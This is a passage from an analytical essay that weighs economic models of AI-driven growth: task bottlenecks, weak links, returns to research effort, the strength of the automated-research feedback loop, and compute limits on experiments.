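| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling, σ near 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
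|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | about 27 times | 100 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | about 720 times | 10,000 times |

The table supports part of the labour argument. As long as people must do a fixed share of the tasks, and tasks are complements, no amount of machine intelligence makes output infinite. But a finite gain can still be so large and fast that few people living through it would care about the limit. At 2 per cent a year, roughly the American average since the late nineteenth century, income takes about 230 years to rise a hundredfold. If it rose that much in thirty years, growth would average nearly 17 per cent a year.

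Real economies would stay below these ceilings because machine input is always finite. With σ = 0.5 and 90 per cent of tasks automated, output rises to 10 when machines supply nine times as much labour as people, and to 50 when they supply 81 times as much.

The ceiling depends on σ, and there is none if σ is 1 or more. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is also the average that one review found for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Other recent studies put that elasticity between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to high wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. These estimates are for whole industries or economies, and AI research may be different.

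### More code, few more releases

In software development, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

As with the researcher who spends 40 of every 100 hours writing code, the rest of the work may limit the gain. If coding used to take 36 per cent of the work on each release and is now 2.8 times as fast, each release takes about 77 per cent of the old working time, so the same team can put out 30 per cent more releases. The 36 per cent is an invented figure, chosen to match the 30 per cent rise. The gap between the increases in coding speed and releases could also arise because programmers used AI to write code that they never meant to release or that was worth less. The downloads suggest another limit, outside the software industry, because people have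 limited time to try new programs.

The study is good evidence that a large speed-up in one task can lead to a much smaller speed-up in delivering the finished product. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI companies are also trying to automate testing and review. If they succeed, the 36 per cent rises to 60 or 80, and the same speed-up has a much larger effect.

### Weak links in the whole economy

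Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back all the others *weak links*. Jones's favourite example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, even though almost everything else on board worked.

To estimate how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth, which suggests that better machines raise productivity mainly when they take over new tasks.

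The calculation relies heavily on the AI tool's estimates. In the main version, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If tasks passed to machines at half the estimated rate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 87 per cent figure deserves little confidence.

Jones and Tonetti ask how much richer Americans would be if some kinds of work became free and unlimited. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy, and with σ = 0.5 unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent. All human thinking work might account for a third. Making it unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3 and by half with σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it with σ = 0.75. These gains are much smaller than the ceilings in the table, partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the other inputs fixed,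 so displaced workers do not move into jobs such as nursing or building and no machines are added.

Their main simulation allows for such changes. Part of each year's output pays for research, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

| Assumption | Growth in output | What happens later |
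|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as they have across private business | 2 per cent a year now, 2.5 per cent by 2075 | Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent above the old trend |
| Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | above 6 per cent by 2030, almost 10 per cent by 2040 | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The figures are still changing. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed growth reaching 13 per cent in the faster case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the year as 2040.

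In the slower case, it makes no visible difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. The forecast for this century depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, and hardly at all on whether technology will always need human labour, which critics and believers spend so much effort debating.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate rule for when the feedback becomes explosive. It covers the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Let *x* be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With their other estimates, growth eventually explodes if

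0.5 + *x*/(1 − σ) > 3

The 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in workers' own productivity, and the 3 is the economy's initial growth rate in per cent. With σ = 0.3, the historical rate of 1.7 per cent gives about 2.9, just below the threshold, and the computer industry's 4 per cent gives about 6.2. The economy would cross the threshold at about 1.75 per cent, so "business as usual" is almost on the line between ordinary growth and an explosion. Near that line, however, any acceleration takes a very long time. The estimates of *x* are too rough for anyone to tell from this rule which side of the line the economy is on.

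Jones thinks growth "could indeed explode", but slowly. In the paper on which the talk drew, he writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

Jones's critics mainly object to the timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to the importance economists give to bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The historical rates of automation do look low for coding, which the leading AI companies automated within about two years. They look much more reasonable for mining, nursing and power-line repair, and the slowest tasks matter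 most in a weak-link model.

### Tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus searched official statistics for signs of runaway growth. He argued that such growth could happen in two ways. Consumers might shift their spending towards goods whose production improves very fast, such as digital services, until those goods made up nearly the whole economy. Or capital might replace labour so well that firms could keep growing by adding machines alone.

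Both routes should be visible in economic data years in advance. In the first, information goods would take a rising share of spending. In the second, owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and productivity growth would speed up. Most of Nordhaus's tests for these signs were negative, and the few positive ones suggested that a singularity was many decades away.

More recent figures are mixed. Information technology's share of income has fallen and average income growth has stayed near 2 per cent, which both count against a runaway. But Nordhaus's second route requires capital's share of income to rise, and its share of private business income did rise, from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. It could have risen for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

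The tests may also give less warning than Nordhaus hoped. He looked for an economy in which capital and labour were already good substitutes. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which growth becomes explosive even though capital and labour need not be good substitutes at any given moment. Firms collect data as a by-product of ordinary work and use it to train machines that take over more tasks. Each task is a bottleneck until a machine can do it, after which capital completely replaces labour in that task. The economy can therefore look safely constrained for a long time.

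The same model supports the sceptics on speed if the stock of machinery stays fixed. The human share of tasks then falls more and more slowly after a quick initial drop. For example, it could be 10 per cent after ten years, 5 per cent after twenty and 2.5 per cent after forty. The explosion comes only when firms can also keep adding machines, as they can in any real economy.

### Growth driven by computing power

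If machines did take over every essential task, the ceiling would disappear. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo describes such an economy, assuming that AI can do any job given enough computing power. He calls a job *bottleneck work* if output cannot keep growing without more of it. In his model, machines take over all the bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep other jobs, but growth does not depend on those jobs. Wages settle at what it would cost to do the same work by computer, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

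Total output then grows as fast as computing power does. If computing power grew by 22 per cent a year, the economy would double about every three and a half years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would be steady exponential growth rather than runaway growth. The economists Trammell and Korinek find in a survey that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

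Restrepo's assumption that computing power can do every job is open to doubt. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes it to fit the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that much of what is hard for people, such as mathematics, is easy for machines, and the reverse. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of thinking, and computing power grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines can take over all the thinking after about 12 years but the physical work only after about 92. Workers keep half of all income during the 80 years between.

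The dates depend on rough guesses. If computing power doubled every year instead, the physical work would last about 27 years. The example also treats robotics as a problem of computing alone, although much of the difficulty with robot hands comes from sensors, durability and cost. Bara allows for physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate, in which case people keep their share of income permanently.

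In Bara's example, the economy would grow by about 10 per cent a year even if people always had to do all the physical work. He assumes that σ equals 1 between thinking and physical work, so more thinking always adds something. Physical work imposes a ceiling only if the two are complements, with σ below 1. Critics who rely on the difficulty of manual work need to show both that machines cannot do it and that extra thinking is a poor replacement for it. The second point is quite plausible for building a house, but less so for running a factory, where better planning can save a lot of labour.

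### Checking what the machines have done

Human checking is another candidate for the last weak link. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once AI agents can do most work cheaply, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify. In their account, the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person check the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

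Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be good at checking AI's work. Junior staff learn judgement by doing routine work, and if machines do that work, fewer juniors will become experts. Existing experts help to train their own replacements by writing down what they know. Using one AI to check another is risky, since both may miss the same errors.

Some of this is already visible in AI research, where people's capacity to review code has become a bottleneck. But some tasks take far more effort to check than others, and checking takes very little effort when a program can do it. Where errors are easy to correct, a company can check a small sample and accept some mistakes, as manufacturers have done for a century. The bottleneck is likely to be most severe where mistakes are serious and show up late, as in medicine, bridge design or the choice of goals for a powerful AI system.

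A company can release an agent's work without checking it, whereas the power stays off until someone repairs the line. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into skipping the checks, which would produce an economy with high measured output and a growing stock of hidden errors. Human checking may therefore limit how much good the machines do without limiting how fast they advance. It would slow a Singularity only if people chose to do it.

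### Whether automation can outrun its bottlenecks

The ceiling formula treats α as fixed, but machines keep taking over tasks, which raises the ceiling. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time machines take over half of the tasks people still do. If the share of tasks people do halves quickly enough, output may never come near the ceiling.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others. Better software, for instance, helps engineers design better chips, which help everyone else. Higher economic output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. They also find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as machines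 take over tasks fast enough. In a simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

The 5 per cent figure is striking because it implies that AI would not have to automate work in hospitals or mines first. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the step that the labour argument disputes, so it provides no evidence on whether AI companies will get that far.

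Tadepalli drops this assumption and works out how fast "fast enough" has to be. In his model of AI research, the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed, and people always do some share of the tasks. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do, and in *efficiency*, how much useful work it gets from each chip on those tasks. Most earlier models combined the two, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

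Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly:

- Each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the ceiling set by human tasks.
- Each doubling must also more than double the amount of work that AI gets from each chip.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks still done by humans become the bottleneck, as Baumol would expect. If only its capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less machine work. A laboratory in that position would have AI that could do nearly everything, but it could not run enough copies.

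In symbols, the capability condition is

*a* / ((1 − σ) × *g*) > 1

where *a* is the yearly rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks through better software and *g* is the growth rate of research effort. A lower σ makes the condition harder to meet, and faster automation makes it easier. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks from which to measure *a*, so Tadepalli estimates it from METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that AI completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He credits a little under half of the progress to better software and the rest to more training compute.

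The left-hand side of the condition comes to 3.45, far above the required 1. Even with σ at 0, the worst case for weak links, it would be about 1.35. On these figures, the remaining human tasks would not prevent an explosion, because machines would take them over so quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, machines take over about 4 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, while Tadepalli's estimates imply that better software alone takes over more than two-thirds of them.

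That estimate may be too high. METR's test tasks are mostly well specified, and the time a task takes an expert is a poor guide to its difficulty when the task is to choose a good research question, which may take ten minutes. Anthropic's count of the work that Claude leads offers a rough comparison. The share left to people fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a pace at which it would halve in a year. If that is the true rate of automation, and better software again accounts for a little under half of it, the left-hand side falls to about 1, which is the threshold. Five months of data from one company are too little for a reliable estimate, but the comparison suggests that the human bottleneck is more likely to remain a constraint than the figure of 3.45 implies.

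Efficiency is closer to the threshold even on Tadepalli's own figures. Each doubling of research multiplies the work AI gets from a chip by about 2.1, barely more than the 2 required, and the plausible range runs from well below 2 to well above it. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published estimates, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are weak and the model leaves out both the computing power that experiments need and the possibility that AI develops better research judgement than any person.

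## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

Even if machines do all of an AI company's research, including choosing the questions, running the experiments and judging the results, progress may still slow down because they will use up the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the machine workforce grows faster than the difficulty of its work.

### Ideas get harder to find

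*Research productivity* is the progress that a given amount of research produces. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that it had fallen in one industry after another. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research as at the start. Research productivity fell by about 6.5 per cent a year, so it halved roughly every ten years.

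Thorstad makes this finding central to his case against the singularity hypothesis and gives other examples. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent.

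Thorstad partly accepts that machines will be better researchers than people. Research gets harder partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines are good at holding large amounts of knowledge. But he thinks the main cause is that the remaining problems are harder, and faster researchers would use up the easier ones correspondingly sooner. He accepts that AI research might go somewhat beyond present knowledge before this matters much. His argument is against growth through many orders of magnitude, where even a slow decline in research productivity would compound over many rounds of improvement.

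The examples are good evidence that research gets harder, but Moore's law is a poor example of it getting too hard for automation to accelerate progress. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of transistors. If chips had been able to design chips, and twice as many transistors had done twice as much research, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and Moore's law would have accelerated. The figure doesn't carry over to AI, since Bloom and his co-authors counted spending on equipment as well as on people, but it does mean that ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an acceleration.

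### Scores that rise in a straight line

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

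This objection depends largely on the choice of scale. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one, whatever their level. If a player's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are the true scale of intelligence. The improvement loop depends instead on how much more research a system can do after each improvement.

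Bostrom had expressed the contest between effort and difficulty as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For instance, a company that had copied one human brain into a computer could simplify the copy and then add other brains, and an AI trained on a small collection of texts could then absorb the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but sees no reason to think such gains would continue round after round. He has a related objection to Chalmers's example of Turing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example concerns skill at design,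 which is not the same as intelligence.

Thorstad is right that a list of possible improvements doesn't show that they will keep coming, but his own examples of industries where research got harder can't establish that AI research will get harder too quickly for automation to keep up. Settling that requires measuring how fast AI research is getting harder.

### The returns to research effort

Economists summarise the answer in one number, the returns to research effort, or *r*. In the simplest case, *r* is how many times the efficiency of AI doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Its role after full automation takes three steps to work out:

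1. For efficiency to double once more, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
2. AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so each doubling also doubles the workforce.
3. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the time. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

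If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many workers to do it, so it takes the same amount of time. Efficiency then grows exponentially at a constant rate, and full automation brings no acceleration. The following table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace of software progress.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for efficiency to rise about a thousandfold |
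|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 9 years |
| 1 | the same | almost 4 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | a little over 2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | about 15 months |

If *r* is below 1, progress slows, but it can do so gradually. At 0.8, an automated laboratory would still make its AI a thousand times more efficient within a decade. Showing that *r* is 0.8 would therefore refute the forecast of runaway progress, but AI could still advance far beyond its present level.

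When *r* is above 1, as in Solomonoff's model, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about 16 months if *r* is 1.9. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually drop below 1, because AI will approach computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord finds that the generation time also makes such infinite growth harder to achieve than these economic models suggest.

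### What past AI research implies

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025) had already argued from historical data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The figures researchers now quote most come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the history of three subfields of AI research, and measured the growth of research effort by counting the distinct authors who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

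Chan and colleagues give wide 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the third lies wholly above 1, so the data for the other two are compatible with progress that fades after automation.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly research would speed up. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective research workforce. Then

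rate of increase of *A* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ describes how much a larger workforce speeds things up at any one time, and *r* equals λ/β. After full automation *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. (The three steps above assume that λ is 1.) The averages for the three subfields are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as now, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

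The paper therefore states that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. The arithmetic is correct, but a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's efforts, as Chan and colleagues point out, which should put λ below 1. If *r* stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years. If λ is 0.5, as in the square-root rule that Cotra used for research labour, it takes almost four. λ therefore has a large effect on how soon any acceleration would be noticeable, although *r* determines whether it happens at all.

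The calculation may be too cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI matched human experts and needed no more computing power than today's systems, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. An automated workforce of that size might start well above today's pace, unless it had to wait for experiments.

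The history behind *r* may not be a good guide either. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so Ho and Whitfill's method may credit researchers with some progress that came from more chips. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs and much smaller gains in small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than the historical figure. On the other hand, most estimates could be too low because they leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

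Counting authors also introduces errors. For example, if the count leaves out a neighbouring field that contributed ideas and grew faster, it understates the growth in effort and makes *r* look too high. Economists have tested the formula on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows how well it describes a workforce that multiplies within months.

These doubts leave *r* close enough to 1 that it could be above or below it. The historical evidence only moderately favours acceleration, and it does not show when full automation will arrive.

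### How strong the loop is today

People still do much of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether the present mixture of people and machines already sustains its own acceleration. In their model the loop has three links. Research makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and capable AI adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

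*r* × (growth in capability per unit of growth in efficiency) × (growth in research effort per unit of growth in capability) > 1

They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

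Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity so far, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the company's survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The staff's figure is very probably too high, and it covers only the part of research that people do. Even this generous estimate of 9 per cent gives the loop only about 56 per cent of the strength it needs.

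That apparently negative answer depends on the value of *r*, and the same paper lists very different estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the formula to some of them, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied *r* | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small pretraining runs) | 0.37 | about 42% |
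| 2.5 times (the largest pretraining runs) | 0.83 | about 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1 | about 15% |
| 10 times (all software improvements) | 2.1 | about 7% |

In the last row, the generous 9 per cent would already be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing more than threefold a year without faster progress, *r* is lower and the loop needs a larger gain from each point. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

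The 9 per cent is also an average, and the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. If, hypothetically, AI had made research 1.5 times as productive over the first ten of the 16 points and raised the total to four times over the last six, each early point would have added about 4 per cent and each recent one about 18, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. OpenAI's hundredfold increase also suggests this, since a company would be unlikely to give so many chips to agents that did little for it. The most important figure is what one extra point is worth now, and nobody has yet published a good measurement of it.

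### When agents run out of easy improvements

Some direct evidence of diminishing returns in automated research comes from a competition among programmers to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. METR researchers compared the programmers' progress with that of AI agents. According to interviews with contributors, human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to apple-pickers who quickly strip the low branches and then cannot reach any higher.

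The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the exact figures may not mean much. The pattern still counts against the idea that a million copies of today's AI would produce an explosion, and it agrees with Lambert's expectation of more repetition as companies add more agents. It is less of a problem for the full loop, in which each generation is more capable than the last and can find improvements that any number of weaker copies would miss. The dispute is then over how much of each improvement goes into running more copies and how much into making the AI better, and the usual estimates of *r* do not separate the two.

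Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. As in the example of machine work and hand work, overall efficiency can then at most double, and a tenfold improvement in that one process already raises it about 1.8 times. The loop might pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration during the early gains and fail it soon afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts quite likely, because AI will be better at the parts of the job where it can easily check its own results. A sudden acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

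### Ramez Naam's estimate

The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. His essay refers to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but on their generous assumptions the loop needs to be only about 1.8 times as strong.

The choice of productivity figure can explain the gap. In their formula, a shortfall of five to ten times corresponds to AI having made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points, which is a plausible guess. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply a shortfall of 3.6 to 7.3 times. Since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, a fivefold shortfall is defensible for that period.

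*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's other arguments. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating in September 2026.

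Later evidence has weakened the last of these points the most. In November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, METR also observed no strong diminishing returns. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

But a doubling of the pace does not by itself show that the loop is strong enough. The company's inputs were also growing, and self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without that growth. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to below half. If Tadepalli is right, Naam was wrong about the acceleration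 but could still be right that the loop is weak.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a conclusion between these positions. As Smith reports, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. From this and their own model, they infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. It doesn't rule one out, because an acceleration requires only that the research workforce grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and the estimates that Chan and colleagues use already include this effect.

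The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects Naam's conclusion for a different reason. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. In both fields AI can try an idea, check the result and practise thousands of times. Patel expects progress in algorithms to speed up radically once AI matches the best human researchers.

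AI's record in mathematics is a strong reason not to assume that its contribution to research will stay small, but it is much less useful as evidence about diminishing returns. Patel himself attributes the progress to AI solving many of the easier problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. A period of very rapid discovery might begin this way, but Thorstad would say that it could end once the easier problems run out.

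Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The larger weakness of his figure is that it measures current research, in which AI still assists people. It therefore can't settle the question he raises in his essay, whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away.

### Why the answers differ

The estimates seem to conflict mostly because they concern different stages of automation. In both papers, acceleration in effect sustains itself if *r* multiplied by the strength of the feedback from better algorithms to research effort is above 1. Chan and colleagues assume full automation, so doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which gives a feedback strength of 1. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, doubling efficiency has so far raised research effort by a little under half, which gives a strength of 0.56. The table multiplies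 the main estimates of *r* by each of these strengths.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution so far (generous estimate) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Full automation | 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

If *r* is 1, we should expect no runaway even after AI has replaced every human researcher, whereas if it is 1.9, a runaway may already be close. These combinations are rough, because Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also include computing power. Still, they suggest that the dispute is more about the value of *r* than about how much AI currently helps with research.

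The papers also measure capability differently. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI system trained with twice the efficiency is worth twice as many researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Cunningham and colleagues use scores on general tests instead. A model might gain several points on questions that have little to do with research, which would not help the feedback loop, or it might gain one point and become good enough that engineers can leave it to run experiments overnight.

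The data also come from different years. The data behind *r* come from a period when people did the research and the number of chips grew quickly. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is an estimate from 2024, before coding agents mattered, and the fourfold gain in productivity comes from a survey in the spring of 2026. Most of these figures therefore predate the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss and the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. A calibration can be out of date within months if the loop is getting stronger as quickly as those results suggest, but the older figures may still be about right if the recent gains came mainly from extra chips.

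AI companies could narrow the range considerably with information they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. They also suggest a cheap survey in which research managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

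## Computing power and time as limits on automated research

A researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model has to test it, which takes chips and time. Automation could provide almost unlimited researchers without adding any chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments and 2,000 researchers, or 50 chips per researcher. If 20 million AI researchers replace them (the number that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's chips could run), 200 have to share each chip. Each then gets about seven minutes of chip time a day, and most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

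### What the chips are for

AI companies use chips for research in four main ways. Researchers try most ideas on small models first, which may need only a few chips for a few hours. They test the promising ones on models closer in size to the company's best, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. A full training run then produces the model that the company releases. Finally, any AI systems that do research need chips to run on.

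Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and the generation of training data. The split is approximate because Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total computing costs with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train.

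Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers. Any computing power used this way is unavailable for experiments. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence, projected that the leading company would use 35 per cent of its computing power for its AIs' experiments and 5 to 10 per cent to run the AIs themselves.

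### Replacing experiments with thought

More researchers could still help when the number of chips is fixed. They could choose experiments more carefully, design them better and stop the hopeless ones sooner. How much this can help depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power.

Suppose the two inputs matter equally at the start, and labour then increases while the number of chips stays the same. The standard formula gives these increases in research effort:

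| σ | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
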